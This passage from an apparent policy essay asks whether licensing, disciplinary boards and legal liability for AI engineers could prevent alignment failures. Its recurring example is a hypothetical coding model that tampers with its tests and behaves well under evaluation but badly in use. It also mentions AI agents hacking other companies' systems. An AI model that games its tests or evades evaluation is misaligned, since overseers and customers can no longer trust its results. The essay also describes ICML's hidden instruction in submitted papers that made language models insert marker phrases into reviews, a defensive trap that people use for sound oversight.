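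The second part of that objection applies strongly to machine learning, where methods can change completely between editions of a textbook. The first part is easier to answer, because legislators could create a new licence with its own exams, as Sharma proposes.

The national council that writes exams for the state boards first offered one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council discontinued it after the April 2019 sitting.

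The exam had only 81 candidates, but that is weak evidence about its quality. The industrial exemption let most software engineers do the same work without a licence, and hardly any employers asked for one. A licence for AI engineers would probably attract few candidates too if the law left it optional in practice.

In Canada, the dispute was instead about the title "engineer", which provincial laws restrict. Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists, asked a court to stop the software company Jobber from using "software engineer" for staff without a licence. Technology companies complained that the restriction made it harder to compete for workers with firms elsewhere. The court refused the request in 2023. The judge found that Jobber's staff were not practising engineering in the sense the law intended, and saw no sign that the title was harming the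 public. Later that year, Alberta changed its law to let software engineers use the title without a licence.

A rule about job titles would be easy to evade in AI, where many people who train models already call themselves researchers. A useful licence would have to cover particular acts, such as approving a training run or a release, whatever the person's job title.

### Who wants to license AI engineers now

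NSPE, the society that represents licensed engineers, has revived the idea of licensing for AI. In a position statement adopted in September 2023, it said that people who "design, develop, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensure standards as traditional engineers (NSPE, 2023). It has since expanded the statement to cover people who deploy such systems or consult on them. The expanded version also adds energy and water to the critical fields where engineers should set safety standards for AI. NSPE wants the other technical staff on a team to meet the same professional and ethical standards on public safety.

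Which systems would require licensed engineers depends mostly on the phrase "direct impact on public safety", which NSPE does not define. A system that controls the valves of a water plant surely has such an impact. A general coding model probably doesn't while it repairs a shopping website, but the same model might repair the water plant's software the next day. Its developers can't know in advance every way customers will use it. A board could license everyone who trains such a model, which would extend licensing far beyond traditional engineering. Or it could license only the people who install the model at the plant, but they would have had no part in the training that taught it to tamper with tests.

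NSPE has the same interest here as in the dispute over the industrial exemption. Even a clear definition would probably leave out much of the AI industry unless legislators repealed the exemption.

As of early December 2026, no legislature in the United States or the European Union appears to have made a personal licence compulsory for AI developers. American lawmakers have focused on companies and models instead. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. An engineer may have to do the work these laws require, but they do not make it a condition of working in the field.

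*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes furthest towards licensing, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

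None of the three bills appears to require engineers to hold a licence. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorted the largest developers by how much they had spent on AI over three years. Unlike a licensing law, it did not consider anyone's degree, exam results or conduct. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

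### Licensing people and licensing models

News reports use "licensing" for two kinds of rule. A licence for a person permits them to do a kind of work, and they keep it when they change employers. A licence for a model permits a company to release a product. The FRONTIER Act involves a third kind. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, outside experts would form licensed organisations under the bill to verify what AI companies do. The table applies each kind to the model that tampers with its tests.

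| Licence for | What the regulator examines | How it might stop the tampering model | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practitioner | Training, exams and later conduct | The engineer reads the logs and refuses to approve the release | She misses the tampering, or gives in to her manager |
| A model | The model's behaviour and the company's evidence | Evaluators catch the tampering and withhold approval | The model behaves well in the tests and badly in use |
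| A verifying organisation | The verifier's competence and independence | The verifier reports the tampering to the regulator | The verifier depends on AI companies for its income |

Licensing a model largely avoids the steps at which a code can fail to affect a system. If evaluators find a fault, nobody at the company has to know a code, apply it or risk a career. The regulator may also withhold approval over a problem that managers ignored when an engineer warned them. But a model can do damage inside the company before release, while its developers are still training and testing it, and at that stage the engineers may be the only people watching. Evaluators also have only a few weeks with a model that its developers have had for months, and the company chooses much of what they see.

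Construction uses both kinds of permission. The building needs a permit, and for many buildings the application must include drawings that a licensed engineer has sealed. A regulator could likewise refuse to consider a model unless a licensed practitioner had signed a declaration that she had examined a sample of the training logs and disclosed any tampering. If she refused to sign, the company could not release the model until it fixed the model or found another practitioner to sign. To make finding another signer harder, the regulator could require the company to disclose who had already declined and why.

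## Records of disciplinary bodies: do sanctions deter?

A signed declaration about training logs means little if nobody ever punishes a false one. Disciplinary bodies can improve a profession's work through removal, as when a board revokes a surgeon's licence and the surgeon stops operating, or through deterrence, when people behave better because they fear a sanction.

Removing someone from practice would achieve less at an AI company than in a hospital, because a company that wants to release a faulty model can give the work to another engineer. To prevent alignment failures, sanctions would therefore have to work mostly by deterring engineers whom no board has ever investigated.

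### What case records can show

Removal is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can follow people after a sanction and count how many still do the same work. To learn whether a sanction deters the offender from reoffending, researchers must compare similar offenders who received harsher and milder sanctions. The effect on everyone else is the hardest to measure, because researchers need both a change in enforcement and a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on complaints, such as patients' deaths or the advice that fake customers receive.

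The number of disciplinary cases is a poor measure of deterrence. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, American medical boards took 3.05 serious actions per 1,000 physicians in 2009, 18 percent below the 2004 peak. Physicians may have behaved better, but the boards may also have become more lenient or run short of investigators.

### Where complaints drop out

The Dutch disciplinary system that enforces the banker's oath has unusually complete records. *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation commissioned by the foundation that runs the system, counts the cases from April 2015 to the end of 2023.

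Anyone can report a bank employee to the foundation's general director. The director screens out weak reports and investigates the rest. After investigating, the director drops the case, offers a settlement or brings a complaint before a disciplinary committee. Either side can appeal the committee's ruling. Sanctions and settlements go into a register that banks can check before hiring someone.

| Stage | Number |
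|---|---|
| Reports from banks | 391 |
| Reports from customers and other outsiders | 905 |
| Investigations the director opened without a report | 35 |
| Cases rejected at the first screening (2016–2023) | 823 |
| Cases dropped after an investigation (2016–2023) | 87 |
| Settlements | 54 |
| Committee rulings | 214 |

Outsiders sent 70 percent of the reports, but banks sent 95 percent of those that led to a complaint before the committee. Leaving aside 76 linked cases about copying customers' signatures, the committee upheld the complaint at least partly in 131 of 141 rulings. It imposed 101 bans on working in banking, lasting from two weeks to three years.

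Most of the offences were simple. In 42 of the 141 rulings, the employee had looked at customers' accounts without a business reason. Others had moved money to their own accounts, and one had claimed expenses for kilometres never driven. The Netherlands introduced the system to restore trust after the financial crisis, but the committee's chair told the researchers that it almost never receives cases about whether employees put the customer's interests before the bank's.

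One likely reason is that the system depends on banks to report their own staff. A bank has good reason to report a clerk who snoops, but much less reason to report a manager whose risky product makes money. Cases also fail when several people share the blame, and the director has dropped some because the investigation did not show who was at fault. Employees who copied signatures received bans, but the director dropped five cases against managers because the managers were not personally involved enough. The director told the researchers that in larger cases a great deal goes wrong and "you can't just point to someone" who is responsible.

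The model that tampers with its tests would present all of these difficulties. If managers wanted the release, the company would be unlikely to report the engineer who approved it. Customers would not know who she was, and many colleagues might share the blame. Even a successful case would probably end after the company had replaced the model, since cases that ended in 2023 with a committee ruling and no appeal had taken an average of 618 days.

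These records can't show whether the system made other bankers more careful, because the law covered every Dutch bank from the same date. Insurers would have been a useful comparison, since their disciplinary system applies to companies, not individual employees. Researchers could have sent fake customers to banks and insurers before and after 2015.

### Advisers who lose one job and find another

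American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, so researchers can follow them from one employer to the next. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. It found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct and that about half of offenders lost their jobs afterwards. Misconduct included regulatory and criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour, but not unproven complaints.

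In the working-paper version, Egan and colleagues report that 44 percent of the advisers who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. So of every 100 advisers who committed misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs, 22 found another within a year, and 28 were out of the industry for at least a year. Some of those 28 might have left anyway, because 19 percent of advisers without recent misconduct also leave their jobs in a given year.

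The offenders' new employers tended to offer lower pay, but they also had more staff with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss people for new offences. An adviser who expected to cheat again could therefore find a fairly tolerant employer.

About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The industry therefore does not remove everyone who cheats. These figures don't show that sanctions fail to deter, because people who have cheated once were probably more inclined to cheat from the start and might have cheated even more without sanctions.

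Engineers could probably move between AI companies at least as easily. The companies compete for a small number of people, and there is no public record of engineers' misconduct. If one company dismissed an engineer for hiding a bad test result, a rival might hire her without hearing about it.

A public register would help only if employers cared what was in it. Egan and colleagues suggest that some advisory firms can hire offenders because their customers don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. An AI company would understand an engineer's record, but it might welcome someone who had hidden a result from a regulator on her managers' behalf, even if it would reject someone who had hidden one from her managers.

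### Physicians who offend again

State medical boards have disciplined far more people than any computing society, so their records should be useful for studying how a sanction affects the person who receives it. In *Sanctions and Recidivism*, a 2007 study of these records, Grant and Alfred found that boards differed widely in how severely they punished physicians, even for similar violations, according to a summary in California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*. Grant and Alfred recommended rehabilitating physicians whose conduct could improve and revoking the licenses of those who kept incurring penalties.

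State medical boards sometimes punish the same offence differently. This is unfair to physicians, but it lets researchers compare how often physicians reoffend after a suspension in one state and after a reprimand in another. The comparison is imperfect because a strict board may also watch its physicians more closely and so catch more of their later offences.

A low repeat rate is weak evidence of deterrence unless it is compared with the rate expected without sanctions. Suppose a board sanctions 100 physicians and 20 of them offend again. The sanctions halved the number of repeat offenders if 40 would have offended again without them, but had no effect if the number would have been 20 anyway.

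*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) examined sanctions in Washington State from 2008 to 2020 and found that clinicians who offended again had timelines and complaints in common. A board might therefore be able to step in before the second offence, but the study recommends more research on whether this would work. Repeat offences can also be hard to count. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes the many obstacles a provider of remedial courses met when it tried to track the people who had taken them.

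Deterrence would be even harder to measure by counting repeat offences among AI engineers. A physician who sees patients every day has constant opportunities to reoffend, while an engineer may help approve only a few major releases in a career. A board could discipline an engineer and see no further offence for ten years simply because she never faced the same decision again.

### Who approved the walkways

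The Hyatt Regency collapse of 1981 shows what a disciplinary case needs when many people have worked on one product. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the hotel's fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one instead of from the ceiling. This roughly doubled the load on the connections that held up the upper walkway. Even the original connections would not have met the city's building code.

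The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. But one had sealed the structural drawings, which made him responsible for them under Missouri law, and the other had managed the project under him. The state board revoked both men's licences in 1986, more than four years after the collapse.

The board could trace responsibility because the drawings showed what the engineers had approved and the seal showed who had approved it. Investigators could also calculate the load and compare it with the building code. An AI company could easily keep similar records by logging who approved each training run and what evidence they had seen, but it would still lack an equivalent of the load calculation.

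Very little of an engineering board's work concerns disasters. State boards publish many disciplinary actions for practising without a licence, missing compulsory training or misusing a seal. In 2017, for example, Oregon's board fined Mats Järlström 500 dollars for practising engineering without a licence. Järlström, who had an engineering degree, had publicly criticised the timing of the state's traffic lights and called himself an engineer. A federal judge later ruled that Oregon's restriction on the title violated his right to free speech.

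A disciplinary board can check in minutes whether someone holds a licence, but it may need years and expert witnesses to decide whether a design was negligent, so it is tempted to pursue the easy cases. A board for AI engineers would face the same temptation, and it would find negligence even harder to prove.

### The caseloads of ACM and IEEE

ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics after the 2018 revision, according to *Disclosure Committee Report* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Only 2 to 5 a year fell within the code's scope and had enough evidence for an investigation. A table in the same article lists 5 to 10 investigations, but this is probably the number of complaints. ACM has more than 100,000 members, so there was at most one such case a year for every 20,000 members.

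| People covered | What the figure counts | Cases a year per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| US physicians, 2009 | Serious actions by state boards | About 31 |
| Dutch bank employees, 2015–2023 | Committee rulings | About 3.5 |
| ACM members, 2018 to early 2023 | Code complaints that ACM could investigate | 0.2 to 0.5 |

These figures cover different stages of the process, and physicians can do more direct harm than most programmers. Still, a member who ignores ACM's code at work has almost no reason to fear punishment by ACM. The article's example of a code violation is a conflict of interest at a conference that ACM does not run, rather than a dangerous product.

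ACM also keeps most of its sanctions private because it wants violators to reform and return to the community, and publicity can follow them long after they have changed. But sanctions can't deter members who never hear of them. After a years-long investigation, ACM expelled one member for gross scientific misconduct and uncovered a ring of researchers who had colluded in peer review. It publicly identified only one member of the ring. When a committee proposed wider disclosure, ACM's lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims.

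Removal seems to work better within ACM's own activities. ACM keeps a database of sanctioned people, which organisers check when someone volunteers, submits a paper or registers for a conference. Almost 400,000 checks over nearly a year found nobody in a role from which ACM had barred them. ACM takes this as evidence that violators comply voluntarily, but with so few sanctioned people, one would expect very few matches anyway.

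IEEE's harshest penalty is expulsion. In 2023, it announced the five-year suspension of a senior member for violating the harassment clause of its code. But its reporting line accepts only reports about IEEE's own business and activities, not about any other organisation, "including the employers of members". IEEE advises members who need help with an employer to consult a lawyer or the employer. An engineer who concealed a dangerous model at work would break IEEE's duty to disclose dangers to the public, but a colleague would have no obvious way to get IEEE to act.

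From the 1970s, IEEE supported several members who had lost their jobs after reporting safety problems, but it ended this support in 1998, according to Walter Elden's *IEEE Ethics* in IEEE Spectrum. Elden campaigns to restore the support. *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs* (Elden, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) objected that IEEE's rules barred its ethics committee from advising individuals or getting involved in disputes with employers. IEEE had given up a way of lowering the cost of refusal, R, in the earlier condition for refusing an order, without making a sanction for obeying any more likely.

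Elden and colleagues also asked for annual reports with anonymised cases. IEEE does not appear to publish its yearly totals, though other societies do. The American Physical Society, for instance, reported receiving 17 formal complaints in 2024 in its *2024 Ethics Report*.

### What machine learning conferences punish

Machine learning conferences run a disciplinary system that punishes hundreds of people at a time. In March 2026 ICML, one of the field's leading conferences, rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because reviewers had broken a rule about using language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they caught the reviewers in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

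ICML had offered reviewers a choice between two policies. One prohibited language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They had drawn the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. Most of the models they tested followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

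The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own papers, as ICML requires of its authors, and the organisers rejected those papers. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation.

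A reviewer who pasted the paper into a chatbot and copied out the answer therefore risked losing a publication to save a few hours, with a high chance of getting caught. Hundreds of people did it even though the hidden instruction used to catch them was public knowledge for most of the review period. Many of them had probably not heard of it, and even a near-certain punishment deters only people who know about it. The mass rejection made the risk widely known, so it may well deter reviewers in future. But fewer detected cases next year would not prove that it had deterred anyone, because reviewers now also know how to remove the hidden instruction.

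ICLR rejects papers whose authors extensively used language models without disclosing it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that authors who neglect their reviewing may have all their submissions rejected, regardless of merit.

Conferences can enforce such rules because they have the paper and the review on file, each review has one named author, and the reviewer has agreed to a precise rule. They also control publication, which researchers badly want. None of these conditions holds for product safety. The evidence that a model tampers with tests is in a company's private logs, and conferences have no rule about when a company may release a model. A ban on publishing would hardly trouble an engineer whose employer keeps its best methods secret. It would mostly hurt academics and the staff of companies that publish their work, who are already easier for outsiders to scrutinise.

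Organisers could extend their reach a little by requiring authors who release a model with a paper to declare which safety tests they ran, and by rejecting papers with false declarations. This would not cover the many commercial models that companies release without submitting a paper.

A planted test would be easier to transfer. An AI company could insert a training run in which a model tampers with its tests into the logs that engineers have to review, and record who reports it. Because the company would know what was wrong and who should have seen it, it could measure, without waiting for a complaint, how often engineers miss or ignore tampering. If it then introduced a penalty for only some teams, it could also see whether the penalty made engineers more careful. But the test would show only whether engineers read the logs and speak up, since no manager has a reason to overrule a warning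 about a run that the company planted.

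## Liability: does the threat of being sued or prosecuted change practice?

Courts can act where a disciplinary body cannot or will not. Anyone injured by a faulty product can sue its maker, and has a financial reason to, whether or not the maker belongs to a professional society. Prosecutors can ask for prison, as they did for engineers at Volkswagen. But negligent individuals hardly ever pay the damages themselves.

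### Who pays when an engineer is negligent

An employer is generally liable for harm its staff negligently cause in the course of their work. The injured person can usually sue the employee as well but seldom does, because the company has far more money. If someone did win damages from an engineer in California, where several leading AI companies are based, section 2802 of the state's labour code would generally require her employer to reimburse her. That applies even if she was obeying unlawful instructions, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful.

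Some of the best figures on how well such arrangements protect individuals come from American police forces. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments had paid about 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against officers. Company directors are nearly as safe. Black, Cheffins and Klausner's *Outside Director Liability* (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything out of their own pockets.

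In the earlier example of an engineer deciding whether to refuse an order, a sanction would have cost her 5 million dollars in damages and lost earnings. If 4 million of that is damages paid by her employer or an insurer, her own loss falls to 1 million. With a 1 percent chance of a sanction, her expected loss is 10,000 dollars if she obeys, compared with 2 million if she refuses. A lawsuit would therefore influence her mainly through her employer, which might change its procedures or bonuses to avoid another lawsuit.

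Whether an employer fixes a harmful model depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for. Suppose a company would have to spend $3 million to stop a coding model from tampering with tests, and releasing the model as it is would cost customers $10 million. The company would fix the model if it expected to pay the full $10 million. If customers could prove and recover only a tenth of their losses, it would expect to pay $1 million and would save money by doing nothing.

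American law keeps that fraction low for software. Negligence law covers injuries and damaged property but generally not purely financial losses, which courts leave to contracts. A shop that loses a week's sales because of the tampering model would probably have to rely on its contract with the AI company, which the company will have written to limit what it owes.

### Why courts have rejected software malpractice

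In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, examined why courts treat programmers differently from doctors. He extended the argument to machine learning in *AI Malpractice* (2024). Malpractice law often favors defendants more than ordinary negligence law does, because courts defer to a profession's customs. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find a whole industry careless. In 1932, for example, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

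In 1979 a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice" in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, a dispute over a business computer that did not do what the seller had promised. The court saw no reason to impose greater liability on an activity just because it was technically complex and important to business. Other judges have pointed out that programmers have no licence, compulsory education or disciplinary board. There are exceptions, such as a 1986 decision in which an Indiana appeals court compared someone who commissions custom software to a patient seeking treatment or a client seeking a lawyer's advice.

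Choi thinks the missing licence is a poor reason to reject malpractice liability for software developers. He argues that the doctrine suits work that is essential to society, can cause severe harm, and divides experts over the right method, and that software development meets all three conditions. For AI, however, he recommended in 2024 that strict liability apply for the time being, so that a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. He argued that AI was not yet essential, so less would be lost if liability discouraged it, and that deep learning experts might come to agree on methods more than programmers had. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard where experts still disagreed and ordinary negligence where they agreed.

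Choi thinks judges could adopt a professional standard of care for unlicensed engineers without waiting for legislators. His argument undercuts part of Sharma's case for a licence, since she expects courts to withhold that standard from engineers who don't have one. So far courts have mostly withheld it, as she expects.

A code can matter in court even if no professional society enforces it. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers state that breaking a rule does not by itself give a client grounds to sue, but may be evidence of a breach of the standard of conduct. Similarly, Naser (2025) explains in *The Engineer's Dilemma* that most US states expect the care of a reasonably prudent engineer without prescribing particular tools, and that courts may treat a professional body's technical guides as a sign of best practice.

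A customer's lawyer could show a jury ACM's demand for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. A clause telling engineers to read a sample of the training logs would be far more useful to the lawyer, because the jury could decide whether anyone had done it. A weak clause would help the company, which could point out that it had done everything its profession asked.

An ethics code can still specify little about the most dangerous capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI regulation, points out that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

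### Patients who can sue and patients who can't

Medicine has the most evidence on whether liability improves work. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, JAMA, 2020) reviews 37 studies that compared doctors and hospitals at higher and lower risk of being sued. The risk differs, for instance, because some states cap the damages a patient can win. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

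| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some or limited evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, such as injuries to the baby | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most of these studies compare slightly more liability with slightly less. A cap on damages leaves doctors with plenty of reasons to fear a lawsuit, so the results can't show what would happen if patients could not sue at all.

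*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, uses the American military to study how the right to sue affects care. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and everyone could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. When a base hospital closed, many soldiers moved to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue, which their families already had. The paper compares the change in the soldiers' care with the change in their families' care.

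"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The study could have missed a small effect on rare outcomes such as deaths. Still, the threat of being sued seems to have led doctors to provide more care without making patients healthier.

*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), another study by Frakes, suggests that liability has a larger effect. It examined states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national custom. The gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 percent. Doctors apparently responded to the legal standard. The response was much larger than the 5 percent in the military study, though the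 two figures measure different things.

If engineers respond to liability as doctors did, the content of the standard may matter more than the size of the damages. That would help in fields where someone can write a precise standard, but this is hard in alignment because so few precautions are known to work. But an AI company that has never had to answer to the people its models harm might respond more strongly than doctors did, just as the first midwifery laws apparently had more effect than later, stricter rules for other occupations.

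### Auditors who sign their names

Making people's responsibility public may also influence them. Accounting firms used to sign company audits in the firm's name alone. In Britain, for financial years ending from about April 2009, the partner in charge had to sign in their own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that after the change there were fewer unexplained accounting adjustments of the kind managers use to make profits look better, and fewer companies that just met an earnings target. Auditors also qualified their opinions more often and charged more.

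That looks like better auditing, but the rule arrived during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. American evidence is less encouraging. Since the end of January 2017, US firms have had to name the partner on a public form. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the change with difference-in-differences methods and found little evidence that it affected the quality or price of audits.

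British partners had to sign the report itself, while the American regulator required only a separate form, partly to avoid exposing partners to additional lawsuits. Signing the report may make partners more careful than filing a form does, or the British improvement may have had little to do with the signature. Neither study provides enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

An AI company could easily publish the name of whoever approved each release. Its managers already know who that is, as accounting firms knew which partner ran each audit, so any effect of publishing it would have to come from outsiders, who would also need some way to judge whether the approval was reasonable.

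### Executives with a named duty

Britain went further with senior bankers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take them. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had.

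Regulators also forbid firms to pay these fines on an employee's behalf, and firms can't insure against them. Employees therefore have to pay the fines themselves, whereas firms or insurers pay nearly all damages.

One case is unusually close to the problem of releasing an AI model. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank 48.65 million pounds in 2022. In April 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, 81,620 pounds because he relied too heavily on the assurances of the supplier running the platform and did not make sure it was ready. An AI executive who releases a coding model because the team reports that it passes its tests would be in a similar position, and a duty like Abarca's would require the executive to ask how the model passes them.

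The case also shows the regime's limits, since the fine came five years after the failure and was small for a bank executive. But no one had to trace the fault to a particular programmer, so the approach could work for a model that dozens of people have shaped.

There is much less evidence on whether the regime has changed behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95 percent of respondents thought it had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But senior people in regulated firms were unlikely to tell their regulator that the regime had made no difference to them. In a 2019 review, the Financial Conduct Authority found that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. As with the Dutch disciplinary system, the rules applied to all banks from the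 same date, so there is no obvious comparison group.

Executives can also be prosecuted for what happens under them. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had got into a warehouse where it kept food. Nobody suggested that Park had caused the infestation, but he had the authority to deal with it and had not done so. He was fined 250 dollars. In Britain, a senior manager who takes a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail commits a crime and can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Criminal liability is the hardest kind to pass on to someone else, because insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, but it is also the hardest to prove where a crime requires intent or recklessness.

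### The engineer, the executive or the company

An engineer often knows the most about how a model behaves, but she can't pay for much damage and may have no authority over the release. The company can pay far more and can change its budget and deadlines. An executive can't compensate many victims either, but has authority over the release and, unlike the company, can be afraid of being sued or prosecuted.

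These differences suggest dividing the liability. The company would compensate the people its model harmed. An executive named in advance would face a fine that insurance could not cover for releasing a model without reasonable checks. An engineer would be personally liable only for what she controls, such as signing a false statement about the logs. The executive would then have a reason to ask the engineer for an honest statement, and she would have a reason to provide one.

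Liability would still fail for the worst accidents. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so the prospect of owing a trillion should deter it no more than the prospect of owing $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest, so regulators would have to prevent those by stopping the model's release.

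### What the current bills propose

Most American proposals would put the liability on the company. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill from the Senate Judiciary Committee, would allow lawsuits against the developers and deployers of AI systems for harm. According to the committee's summary, individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and contracts could not waive people's rights under the act or unreasonably limit liability. These limits on contracts would remove some of the protection that AI companies now write into them.

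The bill may also reach further than its sponsors intended. The text on congress.wiki defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI product, and it covers individuals as well as companies. Read literally, the definition could include an engineer who wrote part of the training code, though a plaintiff would nearly always prefer to sue the employer.

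Several other proposals depend on what a developer should have foreseen. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also seeking a duty of care for AI firms, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers have seen models tamper with their tests so often that such tampering should count as foreseeable by now, but the first case of an entirely new misbehaviour might not, which would leave its victims without compensation.

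Strict liability avoids that problem. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argued that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, and treated the bill, then before California's legislature, as a good but insufficient first step. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has since drafted a bill for states to adopt that would declare developing frontier models abnormally dangerous, a category courts have traditionally used for activities such as blasting. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". That phrase describes an alignment failure almost exactly, but the bill's strict liability covers only catastrophic harm, so a customer with a broken website would gain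 nothing from it.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court would consider a model's control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing before release when deciding whether it was defective. A professional code would then be clearly useful as evidence of what adequate testing involves. Under pure strict liability, by contrast, the developer would pay damages no matter how closely its engineers had followed a code.

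Liability proposals in Congress multiplied in autumn 2026 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company that an agent hacks is a third party because it has no contract with the agent's developer. Senators from both parties have asked for criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

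The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, they had described an outline of the bill that would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they can punish a developer without compensating a company that its model attacked. Letting third parties sue over a model's unintended actions would both punish the developer and compensate the company.

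The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for a replacement, partly because agents have caused incidents during testing, before commercial release. A separate, revised directive on defective products explicitly includes software and is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other losses without proof of negligence. Neither the withdrawn proposal nor the new directive targets individual engineers.

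### Defensive paperwork and concealment

A common objection to personal liability is that people who fear it protect themselves instead of the public, by ordering unnecessary tests, writing reports with a future judge in mind and avoiding recording anything awkward.

The military study supports the first part of this objection, but the effect it found, about 5 percent of hospital spending, is wasteful rather than ruinous. An AI company might similarly write longer reports and run extra evaluations, some of which would find real problems. The waste would be greater if the law rewarded companies for the documents themselves. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a transparency report and had published and followed a safety protocol. A company could meet those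 conditions with a protocol that did not require anyone to look for tampering.

Concealment would be worse, because nobody fixes a faulty model that goes unreported. The medical evidence on this is more reassuring. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 physicians in the United States and in Canada, where patients sue much less often. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors and similar experience of doing so. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of silence, the Canadians should have been noticeably more open. However, the survey relied on doctors' own accounts, and even Canadian doctors can be sued, so fear may still keep some people quiet in both countries.

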